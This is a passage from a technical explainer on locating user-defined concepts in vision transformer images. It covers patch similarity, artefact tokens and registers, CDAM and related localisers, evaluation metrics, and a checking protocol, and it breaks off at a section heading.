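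√(0.25/10 + 1/7,840) ≈ 0.16

Doubling the number of patches per image leaves this at 0.16, while doubling the number of images reduces it to 0.11.

Objects are harder because only some of the patches show them. If a hammer covers a fraction f of each example image, the average over all patches is fμ_h + (1 − f)μ_b, where μ_h is the average hammer patch and μ_b the average background patch. Subtracting μ_b, estimated from contrast images, leaves

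f(μ_h − μ_b)

The vector is shorter but points in the right direction, provided that the contrast images have similar backgrounds. At f = 1/3, the vector may be good enough. At f = 0.03, even a slight difference between the backgrounds can outweigh the object, so the user should mark the relevant patches by hand, which takes a few clicks per image.

A user can test a vector made from [CLS] before trusting it by scoring the patches of a few images in which the concept is easy to locate. If the concept is stripes, for example, and striped patches score no higher than plain ones, the vector doesn't work on patch tokens, even if it separates whole images perfectly.

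### Content from elsewhere in the image

A patch token that resembles "stripes" need not come from a striped patch. In every block, each patch attends to the others much as [CLS] does:

T_i′ = T_i + Σ_j α_ij V_j

where α_ij is the weight that patch i places on patch j. (The formula leaves out the normalisation and the output matrix.) If a patch of grass gives 10% of its attention to a zebra's flank, and the flank's value adds 2 units of stripes, the grass gains 0.2 units. Several such blocks in a row can make the grass look striped to any method that reads only its final token.

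Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured how much a single patch token reveals about the whole image. Using the largest DINOv2 model, they took one ordinary patch token at random from each image and trained a linear classifier on these tokens. It chose the correct ImageNet class out of a thousand for 65.8% of images, against 86.0% with [CLS]. Some of the patches lay on the object, but a patch 14 pixels wide rarely shows enough to identify a breed of dog, so the tokens probably also held information from the rest of the image. They held less of the information needed for finer distinctions, such as between models of cars, where accuracy was 10.8% from an ordinary patch and 91.5% from [CLS].

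The tokens still are strongly tied to their own positions in the image. A linear model predicted a token's exact grid position 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.79 (presumably in patches). Patch similarity can therefore locate a concept, but the user can learn little from a faint halo around an object.

To check whether a patch scores high because of something elsewhere in the image, the user can cover the suspected source and run the image again. If the "stripes" score of the grass drops from 3 to near 0 when a grey rectangle hides the zebra, the score came from the zebra. A small drop is weak evidence, because the rectangle is an unusual input and can change the score itself.

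Tokens from earlier blocks have gone through fewer rounds of mixing with other tokens, but they also represent fewer abstract concepts. An earlier layer may therefore work better for a texture such as stripes than for an object such as a hammer. Longer training can make the last layer's patch tokens worse, as it did in DINOv3 before Gram anchoring.

### Artefact tokens and registers

In some models, a few patch tokens lose almost all information about their patch. Darcet and colleagues noticed this when DINOv2 did badly in LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from patch features without labels and had worked well with the original DINO. About 2% of the tokens had roughly ten times the usual length. They were mostly on uniform background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

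In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens separated from the others around block 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. The same kind of test as before shows what they contain:

| Test on the largest DINOv2 model | Ordinary patch token | Artefact token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the patch's position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Reconstructing the patch's pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
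| Recognising the aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Recognising the car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. The token for a patch of empty sky can therefore represent the zebra below it well.

Such a token distorts a patch-similarity map in two ways. First, its dot product with the concept scales with its length, so it scores ten times higher than an ordinary patch with the same cosine similarity. Using cosine similarity, or taking tokens after the final layer normalisation, largely fixes this. Second, the token's direction represents the image rather than the patch, and rescaling can't correct that.

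Their remedy is to train the model with register tokens, which it can use as storage instead. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they used four. With registers, LOST's score on one standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for a DINOv2 model and from 11.7 to 27.1 for the supervised model DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the long tokens had disappeared there too, so removing artefacts doesn't guarantee better localisation.

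Which models need this is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Darcet and colleagues found long tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found long tokens in small models, including the small DeiT-III and the base-size OpenCLIP. The original DINO had none, which helps users of its ViT-S/8 model.

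Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish excess attention from excess token length, which earlier work had treated as one problem. They show that some patches in the large DINOv2 model receive very high attention from [CLS] even though their tokens have ordinary length. Because excess attention distorts CDAM and excess length distorts patch similarity, a model can give a clear map with one method and a distorted map with the other. The user therefore has to check attention and length separately.

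The best way to check length is to plot a histogram of token lengths, measured before the final normalisation. In an affected model, the histogram has a second peak far to the right. A fixed rule such as "the longest 2%", which Baxevanakis and colleagues use for some of their tests, flags 2% of the tokens in every model, even one without artefacts.

Registers have since become a normal part of new designs such as DINOv3, and *ViT-5* (2026) uses four by default in an updated vision transformer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect in existing models without retraining, by finding the neurons that create the long tokens and editing their activations while the model runs.

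### Why only a few patches stand out

Even among ordinary tokens, most patches that show a concept don't stand out from patches without it. Goldberg and colleagues measured this with human outlines of materials such as wood, glass and fabric. They scored every patch by its dot product with a concept vector and set a threshold at the 98th percentile of scores from images without the material. At the best layer, on average only about 40% of the patches showing the material scored above that threshold.

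The comparison excluded the background of images that contained the material, so that content leaking from one patch to another wouldn't affect the result. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure halos.

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of attention. Let s_i be the concept score of patch i. Some attention heads, they assume, both look for the concept and write it back: patches that have it attend to others that have it, and receive more of it. One block then changes the score to

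s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, with α_ij = softmax(γ s_i s_j)

where γ sets how strongly the concept steers attention, λ sets how much the head writes back, and the softmax runs over the patches j. Take ten patches, three with scores of 3, 2 and 1 and seven with 0, and let γ = 0.2 and λ = 1.

| Score before | Attention-weighted average received | Score after | Gap to the next score down |
|---|---|---|---|
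| 3 | 1.46 | 4.46 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 0 (seven patches) | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |

Every gap was 1 before, and all have grown, the top one most. Repeating the step pulls the strongest patches away from the rest. The seven patches that had none of the concept now score 0.6 each, which is the leakage described above.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that all such gaps grow in the simplified model. The upper gaps grow fastest where a patch's attention falls on a few high scores and many low ones. After many steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme patches, all the high-scoring patches receive nearly the same amount, and their relative differences fade. They argue that real networks have too few layers and too much noise to reach this stage. They call the patches whose scores have separated from the rest SuperActivators.

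The theory has some support from real models. For every concept tested, each model had at least one head that behaved roughly as the theory assumes, and the median was six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads shrank the gap between the top patches and typical ones more than removing random heads did. However, the theory assumes that the scores start out lopsided and doesn't explain why.

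A user should therefore not expect a patch-similarity map to highlight an object evenly. Even when the model represents a concept well, it can be normal for the map to show a few bright patches on a zebra's flank, with the rest hardly brighter than the grass.

### Detecting the concept by its strongest patch

If only a few patches give a clear signal, averaging over all of them hides it. Goldberg and colleagues instead call a concept present when the highest patch score in the image exceeds a threshold. They tested this with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which processes images and text, and CLIP's vision transformer ViT-L/14. The test used 29 concepts, such as "bus", "chair" and "animal", and the 5,000 images in the 2017 validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that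 are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and type of concept vector | Strongest patch | [CLS] | Average over patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, linear classifier | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Llama, average of examples | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| CLIP, linear classifier | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, average of examples | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The strongest patch scores highest in every row, but the margin varies widely. The gain is large in the first row, where the model's [CLS] token did poorly. For CLIP with averaged examples, which is closest to the procedure here, the gain over [CLS] is only 0.04. The gain was slightly larger on two other sets of photographs, with scores of 0.79 against 0.72 for objects and parts, and 0.55 against 0.49 for materials.

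These results also come from far more data than a user would collect. Each concept had at least 100 to 300 labelled images, depending on the dataset, and validation images determined the best layer and threshold for each concept. The tests included no DINO model and no concept for a pattern such as stripes.

The choice of layer carries over more easily. For images, Llama's concept vectors most often worked best about 78% to 90% of the way through the network, and accuracy fell slightly at the end. In a model with twelve blocks, this corresponds to the tokens after about the ninth to eleventh block. If the last block gives a poor map, those tokens are worth trying before giving up on the concept.

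The threshold has to come from the highest patch score in each contrast image. If a user instead sets it at the 98th percentile of all contrast patch scores, a typical image without the concept has about 16 of its 784 patches above the threshold, so nearly every image may count as a detection. The earlier rule for the false alarm rate still applies when the threshold is based on each image's highest score. New images should also have the same resolution as the contrast images, because a maximum over more patches tends to be higher.

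This detection rule does not require the strongest patch to lie on the object. An artefact token in the sky that summarises the whole image could produce a correct detection in the wrong place, so good detection scores are not evidence of good location maps.

### How well the maps match human outlines

Goldberg and colleagues tested location separately, again against human outlines, by comparing plain patch similarity with nine attribution methods. These methods estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a score, here the average cosine similarity between the image's tokens and a target vector.

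The target was either the usual concept vector or a local one, computed by averaging the tokens of the image patches whose concept scores exceeded the detection threshold. For a photograph with a bus, the local target describes how the model represents that bus in that picture, rather than buses in general.

The local target usually helped the attribution methods. With CLIP and classifier vectors on COCO, it raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.35 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.29 to 0.40 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding parts of the input. The maps also did better in tests that add or remove the highest-ranked parts of the input.

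Plain patch similarity nevertheless scored higher than all nine attribution methods in several cases. The table shows F1 scores for concept vectors made by averaging examples. For the attribution methods, it gives the best of the nine scores in each case, which slightly favors them.

| Model and images | Patch similarity | Best attribution, concept vector | Best attribution, local target |
|---|---|---|---|
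| CLIP, everyday objects (COCO) | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, objects and parts (Pascal) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, materials (OpenSurfaces) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Llama, everyday objects (COCO) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama, objects and parts (Pascal) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama, materials (OpenSurfaces) | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

For everyday objects, the simplest method was the best on both models, but for materials it was the worst by a wide margin. This is possibly because a material such as a wooden floor covers a large area with little to distinguish its patches, so only a few stand out and the map misses the rest. Stripes are more like a material than an everyday object, so the figures for materials are probably the better guide for someone using stripes as the concept.

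The local target did not help patch similarity itself, lowering its score on COCO with CLIP from 0.56 to 0.51. An average of the few strongest patches may describe a dog's face well but its back legs poorly, so comparing every patch with that average could narrow the map to the part that was already bright.

These scores measure agreement with people's outlines, not whether the patches influenced l. CDAM was not among the nine methods, all of which explained an average over tokens, whereas CDAM explains the similarity of [CLS]. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of the two maps is better for a given model. Both take little compute. A patch that is bright in both maps resembles the concept and helped the image resemble it. A patch that is bright only in the patch-similarity map may show the concept without having affected [CLS] in the last layer.

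### Older and related localisers

Most methods for locating a user's concept belong to one of the same two families. Goldberg and colleagues place Lucieri and colleagues' 2020 concept localization maps in the attribution family. The method takes the concept vector as its target and looks for the parts of the input that produce the match.

Visual-TCAV, which De Santis and colleagues published in 2024, compares directly. As Elisha and colleagues describe it, the method takes the difference between the average activations of example and contrast images and averages it over all positions, which leaves one weight w_h for each channel h of a convolutional network. The map is

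M(p) = max(0, Σ_h w_h a_h(p))

where a_h(p) is the activation of channel h at position p. The sum is a dot product between the activations at one position and a concept vector, so this is patch similarity with the negative scores removed. In a convolutional network, the activations at p mostly describe the part of the image around p, so the method doesn't face the same mixing across the whole picture.

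ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, uses the same kind of map but builds the concept vector from outlined regions instead of whole images. It then multiplies the map by a measure of each position's relevance to a class, so that only positions that are both similar to the concept and relevant to the class remain bright.

ConEx makes maps only for convolutional networks, but its scaling method is worth borrowing for vision transformers. It divides every map by the score of the concept's average example and caps the result at 1. If the average striped patch scores 4, an image whose best patch scores 3 reaches 0.75, while an image without stripes whose best patch scores 0.5 reaches only 0.13 and stays nearly blank. Rescaling each map to its own maximum, as Brocki and colleagues do, would make the best patches in both images equally bright.

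CHILI, a method for CLIP from *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025), extends the contribution approach beyond the last layer. Each block adds its output to [CLS], so the final vector is a sum of the blocks' outputs. CHILI uses this to split the similarity between an image and a caption by block, head and patch, which gives every patch a content term of the form A_i V_i · u in every block. These terms include what [CLS] collected before the last layer, which CDAM misses. They still leave out indirect routes, such as when information about stripes passes from the flank to the grass in block 5 and from the grass to [CLS] in block 8.

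CHILI then cleans up the maps with a median filter, which replaces each patch's value with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it to remove isolated artefacts. It also weights each head by how well its maps overlap with known outlines, so that heads that respond to context count for less.

The gains are small. For object parts in ImageNet photographs, the overlap between map and outline rose from 46.2% to 47.7%, and for whole objects from 57.1% to 60.2%. Detecting whether a part was present at all remained close to chance. CLIP's plain score for a bird part averaged 15.58 in images that showed the part and 15.61 in images of the same species that didn't. CHILI's best result for detecting parts was 0.596, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images with a missing part are more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's score, so the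 test may make CLIP look worse than it is.

The median filter can erase thin concepts. A tail one patch wide fills only three of the nine cells in a 3 × 3 square, so the median comes from the background and the tail disappears from the map. The filter is better left out for models without artefact tokens, such as the original DINO.

Computing the head weights requires images with outlines, which a user with ten photographs of stripes doesn't have. But CHILI computes the weights over many concepts at once, so the user could get them from a public dataset and apply them to a new concept, using a vector from the example images in place of the caption. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only captions, so the resulting map would need checking before use.

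## Checking whether a concept map is right

A concept map can be right in the sense that it marks the region where a person sees the concept, or in the sense that it is faithful to the model, marking the region that drives the similarity score g. The two regions differ whenever the model relies on something other than what the person has in mind.

In the picture of tools from Brocki and colleagues, the "hammer" map also highlighted the wooden handles of screwdrivers. Comparing the map with a mask around the hammer would count those handles as errors. But if blurring them lowers g, the map describes the model correctly, and the mistake comes from the model or the example images. Attention maps from DINO, by contrast, outline objects well but can't show what drives the score for a particular concept.

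Faithfulness and overlap with human outlines can also move in opposite directions when only a setting changes. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) tested BiCAM, which adds up attention-weighted evidence from several blocks of a vision transformer. Making the attention weights more even raised BiCAM's faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered its overlap with human outlines from 0.370 to 0.206. The map covered less of the object (26%, down from 59%), but more of the marked area lay on the object (68%, up from 61%).

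### Overlap with masks

To compare a map with a mask M, the user picks a threshold, collects the patches above it in a set B, and computes

IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

IoU (intersection over union) is the same as the Jaccard score. Suppose a zebra's flank covers 200 patches. A map with 50 bright patches, all on the flank, has an IoU of 50/200 = 0.25. A map with 300 bright patches that include the whole flank has an IoU of 200/300 = 0.67, although a third of its bright area is wrong. *SL-CBM* (2026) corrects for such oversized regions by dividing by the bright area alone, which gives 1.00 and 0.67. This version doesn't penalize a map for missing part of the flank, so it is best to report both scores.

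The energy pointing game avoids the threshold. It measures the share of the map's total positive score that lies inside the mask:

E = Σ_{i in M} max(S_i, 0) / Σ_i max(S_i, 0)

A random map gets an E equal to the mask's share of the image, here 200/784 = 0.26. As *CE-FAM* (2025) points out, a few intense patches inside the mask can produce a high score, so E does not measure how much of the mask the map covers. This limitation is acceptable for vision transformers, where often only a few patches show a concept strongly.

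The simple pointing game is too easy because it checks only whether a map's brightest point lies inside a box around the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point would usually fall inside one. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's channels by their average gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 on the transformer Swin-B. With exact outlines instead of boxes, only 51% of its energy lay on the object, compared with 18% for a random map.

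None of these measures uses g, so they work unchanged for concept maps. However, the mask has to outline the concept rather than the object. For example, a mask for stripes should leave out the zebra's dark muzzle. The test should also include images without the concept, because otherwise a method that marks something in every image would not be penalized for it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its test of bird parts, which covers only images where the model correctly predicted the part.

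### Removing patches in order of importance

Deletion tests faithfulness by blurring or covering the highest-scoring patches first and recording how fast the model's output falls. Insertion starts from a fully blurred image and restores the highest-scoring patches first. A good map gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

Brocki and colleagues describe nearly the same test as removing the most important pixels first (MIF) and the least important first (LIF). Restoring the top 30% of a blurred image gives exactly the same picture as blurring the bottom 70% of the original. With the same fill, the insertion area therefore equals the LIF area, and the deletion area equals the MIF area. Their fidelity score is the difference:

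fidelity = A_LIF − A_MIF

Suppose an image has four regions of equal size that contribute 6, 3, 1 and −2 to g, for a total of 8, and that removing a region removes only its own contribution.

| Order of removal | g after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 8, 2, −1, −2, 0 | 0.75 |
| Least important first | 8, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 7.25 |

The fidelity is 6.5. A random order gives 0 on average, because its reverse is also a random order. If the user ranks the regions by absolute value, the region with −2 moves ahead of the one with 1 and fidelity drops to 5.0, so signs matter for CDAM maps. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all maps in their benchmark, which would count CDAM's strongest evidence against a concept as evidence for it.

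The test needs two changes for a similarity score. A class probability always lies between 0 and 1, but g has no fixed scale, so large scores would dominate an average over images. Let g(p) be the score after blurring a fraction p of the image. The user can rescale it to

r(p) = [g(p) − g(1)] / [g(0) − g(1)]

which starts at 1 and ends at 0. If g falls from 6 to 3 after 10% of the patches, and the fully blurred image scores 1, then r(0.1) = 0.4. If blurring the whole image hardly lowers g, the user should leave the image out or change the fill, since there is no drop to explain. The concept vector should also be the difference between the averages of the example and contrast images. With a plain average, blurring can change g merely by making the picture look less like a photograph.

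The fill used in a deletion test has to destroy the concept. Blur removes fine stripes but leaves "red" almost intact, so a perfect map for "red" would fail the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine fills on a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations. Deletion rankings of attribution methods changed so much with the fill that the paper calls the measure unreliable, and insertion was somewhat unstable too. A user should try at least two fills and trust only differences that appear with all of them.

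A related measure, average drop, is how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted region is kept. A map that is bright almost everywhere scores well because it keeps nearly the whole image. *SL-CBM* notes that average drop doesn't detect a deliberately fake map, Fake-CAM, and prefers to measure how much the probability rises.

A map can also score well by exploiting the model's response to unnatural inputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised coloured maps directly for their effect on a classifier's output. Without constraints, these maps made the vision transformer DeiT-Small output the target class in 99.5% of cases even when the image was completely black. With a constraint on the model's internal activations, the rate was 0.1%. CDAM is less exposed to this problem because it does not optimise its maps for the output, but a good fidelity score still does not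 prove that a map shows how the model normally works.

Removing tokens instead of pixels avoids having to fill in the removed pixels, and it tests CDAM directly on the tokens it scores. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) set patch tokens entering the last block to zero and kept [CLS]. They searched for a small set of patches that preserves the predicted class and from which no single patch can be removed without changing that class. For a concept, the user would instead require g to stay above the presence threshold. A zeroed token can still receive attention, so setting its attention logit to minus infinity is cleaner.

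If g falls when the user removes the bright tokens but not when the user blurs the same patches, the map describes the last layer correctly, and earlier blocks probably moved the information into those tokens from elsewhere in the image.

### Box sensitivity

Unlike fidelity, which depends only on the order of the scores, box sensitivity also tests their size. Brocki and colleagues blur a square of s × s pixels at a random place, add up the map's scores inside it, and record the change in the output. They repeat this 100 times per image and compute the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the output changes. They then vary s and take the area under the curve of correlation against s.

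Removing squares works much better than removing scattered pixels. When Brocki and colleagues removed random pixels, the correlation was below 0.1 for every method, because the remaining neighbours still showed what was there. This probably explains a negative result from Nishankar and colleagues. Their "faithfulness correlation" test changed 224 pixels at a time, or 0.4% of an image, and used 20 trials. The average correlations for all methods lay between −0.072 and 0.085, with no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. With twenty pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√19 = 0.23, so the test measured almost only noise.

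For a concept map, g replaces the class logit. Rescaling or shifting g does not change the correlation, so g does not need to be normalised. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses a similar correlation between changes to image regions and changes in a concept's score. For blood vessels in retinal photographs, this correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 on four datasets, so concept scores can give a clear signal in such tests.

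A user who can draw a box around the concept can also test g without a map. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) sets the pixels in the box to zero and compares the concept's score before and after. If g barely changes when the stripes are removed, the concept vector measures something other than stripes, so no map made from it can correctly show where the stripes are.

### Switching the target

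A map might pass all these tests just by finding the most prominent object. To rule this out, Brocki and colleagues take an image with two labelled objects, treat one as the target, rank the pixels with the other object's map, and measure the effect on the target's logit. The target-switching score is the fidelity with the target's own map minus the fidelity with the other object's map, so it is zero for a method that ignores the target.

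Wróbel and colleagues report that, on a DINO model, the method LeGrad put 82.3% of its attribution inside the object's box, the second-best result of seven methods. But it scored lowest, at 29.0%, in a test with grids of pictures from different classes. LeGrad located objects but did not reliably pick out the requested one.

For concepts, the user needs images that contain two of them, such as a person in a striped shirt holding a hammer. The "hammer" map then determines the order of removal, while the user records the similarity to "stripes". This wrong map should have a fidelity near zero, but it need not reverse the effect. Classes compete during training, so evidence for one often counts against another, but nothing makes averages of example images compete in this way. Overlapping concepts, such as "stripes" and "zebra", are unsuitable because their maps should be similar.

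### Compactness

Brocki and colleagues measure compactness as the share of pixels with a score below 5% of the image's maximum. The measure uses only the map, so it applies directly to concepts. As defined, it counts every negative patch as empty, so measuring how much of the map is blank requires absolute values.

Compactness measures how readable a map is, not whether it is correct. A map with one bright patch in a random place has a compactness of 783/784. Nishankar and colleagues found that coarse maps can look more concentrated because their cells are larger, so compactness is useful only for comparing maps with the same grid.

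### How CDAM scored

Brocki and colleagues ran these tests on a DINO ViT-S/8 with a linear ImageNet classifier. They used one set of 1,000 images with several labelled objects and another of 1,000 random ImageNet images. In the first set, they excluded pairs of labels that referred to the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop". They used blur as the fill in every test. They chose the noise level for Smooth CDAM and the older SmoothGrad by performance on 200 separate images.

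Among the methods compared, relevance propagation combines the attention maps of all layers, weighted by their gradients. Partial LRP passes the output backwards using redistribution rules. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Fidelity, several objects | Box sensitivity, several objects | Target switching | Fidelity, random images | Box sensitivity, random images | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
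| CDAM | 632 | 12.2 | 739 | 623 | 11.3 | 0.88 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 13.0 | 708 | 753 | 12.9 | 0.88 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 12.4 | 823 | 890 | 11.9 | 0.75 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 10.0 | 293 | 957 | 12.7 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 8.6 | 681 | 733 | 9.0 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 7.6 | 540 | 644 | 8.3 | 0.84 |
| Input × gradient | 439 | 3.5 | 433 | 465 | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Attention map | 393 | 4.8 | 0 | 771 | 9.1 | 0.56 |
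| Partial LRP | 348 | 4.5 | 3 | 674 | 8.4 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | −4 | 0.4 | −11 | −10 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

CDAM's clearest strength is telling objects apart. Subtracting the target-switching score from the fidelity gives the fidelity with the wrong map, which is −107 for CDAM and 350 for relevance propagation. Relevance propagation's wrong map still scored more than half as high as its right one (643). CDAM's wrong map did worse than a random order because it tended to rank the right object's pixels last. Grad-CAM also told objects apart well, with a target-switching score of 681.

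On random images, which often have only one main object, relevance propagation had the highest fidelity, with 957 against 890 for Smooth CDAM. Plain CDAM scored only 623, less than the unmodified attention map (771). It did worse than the attention map only when the most important pixels were removed first, with an area of 801 against 580 (lower is better). When the least important pixels were removed first, CDAM was slightly ahead, with 1,423 against 1,352. One possible reason for the low score is that CDAM's few bright patches cover too little of the object, so the rest of the object keeps the logit high after those patches are removed. Plain CDAM is therefore a poor choice for a picture with one obvious object if fidelity is the goal.

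All of these tests used class logits as targets, so the only evidence for the concept version is a few pictures. Good class results are encouraging because the two versions differ only in the target. But a concept vector comes from ten to thirty images, far fewer than the large labelled collection used to train a classifier's weights, and the benchmark can't measure the errors added by using so few images.

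### Comparison with work from 2026

Neither Su and Luo nor Nishankar and colleagues included CDAM in their comparisons, but both tested close relatives. BiCAM's score for a single block is

Σ_h A_i^h V_i^h · u^h

which is the CDAM score with the attention weights held constant, apart from the softening of those weights. Su and Luo tried different numbers of blocks on a supervised ViT-B/16, using photographs from the Pascal VOC collection:

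| Blocks included | Overlap with outlines (IoU) | Faithfulness (LIF − MIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Last block | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

The last block alone did worst on both measures, which suggests that CDAM misses a good deal by stopping at that block. It is uncertain how far this applies to DINO, because the tested model had 16-pixel patches and supervised training, and its attention maps may be less tidy than DINO's. For comparison, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of all layers together, scored 0.069 and 0.148 on the two measures.

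The last block does better in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues. On ViT-B/16, they computed Grad-CAM from the normalised tokens entering that block, the same ones that CDAM uses. Grad-CAM put 56% of its energy inside the object's outline, the highest share of the six methods they scored this way. Input times gradient, traced back to the pixels, put 31% there. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Su and Luo counted only patches above half of the map's range. That measure penalises a map with a few very bright patches, while an energy score does not.

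Rankings also change between papers. Grad-CAM had higher fidelity than Integrated Gradients in both tests by Brocki and colleagues. But *Learn to Rank* (2026), which used black as the fill in one of its tests, reported a difference between insertion and deletion of 0.202 for Grad-CAM and 0.351 for Integrated Gradients. Khadka and colleagues found Grad-CAM very poor on two vision transformers, with an average drop of 79%, compared with 8% for their own method. A user who changes the model, the fill or the target therefore can't assume that CDAM will keep its rank in the table.

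### The missing black square

In Brocki and Chung's coloured-square experiment, similarity scores from the concept vector for black squares clearly separated 10,000 faces with a black square from 10,000 without one, but the concept map highlighted only parts of the square's edges. Dark eyeglasses had the same problem, while bright teeth stood out in the maps more than they should have.

Brocki and Chung don't spell out why the gradient calculation fails in very dark regions, but their formulas suggest a mechanism. The network consists of units that output max(0, x). One of their two methods, Rectified Gradient, passes a gradient R back through a unit with output x only if

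x · R > τ

where τ is a threshold. The other, Guided Backpropagation, uses τ = 0. Black pixels have the value 0, so a unit that receives only black pixels may have an output close to zero. With x = 0.05, R = 4 and τ = 1, the product is 0.2 and the rule blocks the gradient. A unit over a bright region with x = 2 and the same gradient reaches 8 and passes. Units at the edge of the square also receive some bright pixels, which would explain why parts of the edges appeared. The similarity score does not depend on this rule because the model computes it in the forward direction.

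CDAM should not fail on black patches for this reason. It doesn't use the rule, and a black patch still has a nonzero token, partly because the model adds a position vector to it. However, CDAM can miss concepts in patches that receive almost no attention from [CLS]. Inserting a concept at a known place can reveal either problem and requires no masks.

### Random models and random concepts

A map may look convincing because it traces the outlines in a photograph, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Brocki and colleagues, tested for this by randomising the training labels or the model's weights. Many attribution methods still gave similar maps. Such a map can't explain what the model learned, because it would look the same for a model that had learned nothing.

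To apply the weight test to a concept map, the user replaces the weights of the last block with random numbers, recomputes the concept vector and the map, and correlates the new map with the old one. Randomising more blocks, from last to first, makes the test stricter. A high correlation is a reason to reject the method, but a low one is only weak evidence for it, since a map of pure noise would also pass.

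A random concept is the counterpart of random labels. The user draws 99 sets of ten contrast images, turns each set into a concept vector, subtracts the average contrast image, and scales the result to the length of the real concept vector. Without this scaling, the real map could be brighter only because its vector is longer. If the user has stored the 384 coordinate maps, the 99 random concept maps can be computed without further backpropagation.

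The highest patch score in the real map should exceed the highest score in each of the 99 random maps, which would happen by chance only 1% of the time. Comparing the maps patch by patch is too lenient, because about 8 of 784 patches would beat all 99 random scores by chance. *FaCT* (2025) similarly corrects its measure of how consistent a concept is across images by subtracting the result for a random concept with random maps.

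Random concepts can also be used to correct for attention. With one head and fixed attention weights, both S_i and the standard deviation of patch i's scores over the random concepts contain the factor A_i, so dividing S_i by this standard deviation cancels it. The corrected map shows where the concept is, but no longer shows how much each patch contributed to g.

### A protocol for ten example images and no masks

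Besides the example images, the user needs a few hundred contrast images and about ten new photographs in which the concept fills only part of the frame.

1. **Check presence.** Compute g for each new photograph and leave out those below the threshold set with held-out contrast images. Their maps would be hard to interpret.
2. **Insert the concept.** Leave one example image out of the concept vector, cut a striped crop from it, and paste the crop into ten contrast images at different places. Paste a plain crop of the same size into copies of them. If g is no higher with the stripes, the vector is at fault or the crop is too small. If g is higher but the map misses the stripes, the map is at fault.
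3. **Mark one point.** Click on the centre of the concept in each new photograph before looking at the map. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses such centre points where masks are missing. Count a hit if the brightest patch lies within three patches of the click. This circle contains 29 of 784 patches, so a random patch hits 3.7% of the time. Scoring each map against the clicks from the other photographs shows how many hits come from the habit of centring the subject.
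4. **Measure fidelity.** Remove patches in ten steps, most important first and then least important first, with both blur and grey as the fill. Repeat this with the order given by the attention map. If the two orders were equally good, the concept map would win on at least nine of ten photographs only about 1% of the time.
5. **Compare with random concepts.** Make the 99 random maps for each photograph and check whether the real map's highest score exceeds all of theirs.
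6. **Randomise the weights.** This is necessary only once for each combination of model and method.

Steps 2 and 3 test location, and step 4 tests faithfulness. If a map does well in step 4 but misses the clicks in step 3, the user should check whether the example images share what the map marks instead. If the map hits the clicks but has no better fidelity than the attention map, it may be useful for finding stripes, but the user shouldn't present it as an explanation of the similarity score.

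## When a single direction does not capture the concept

Every step so far treats a concept as one direction in latent space. The user computes a single vector l_c, and an image scores higher the further it lies along that vector. This assumes that no other concept shares the direction, that all striped images differ from the rest in the same way, and that the stripes' position in the frame does not matter. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the vector separates the example images from the contrast images.

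### Related concepts with overlapping vectors

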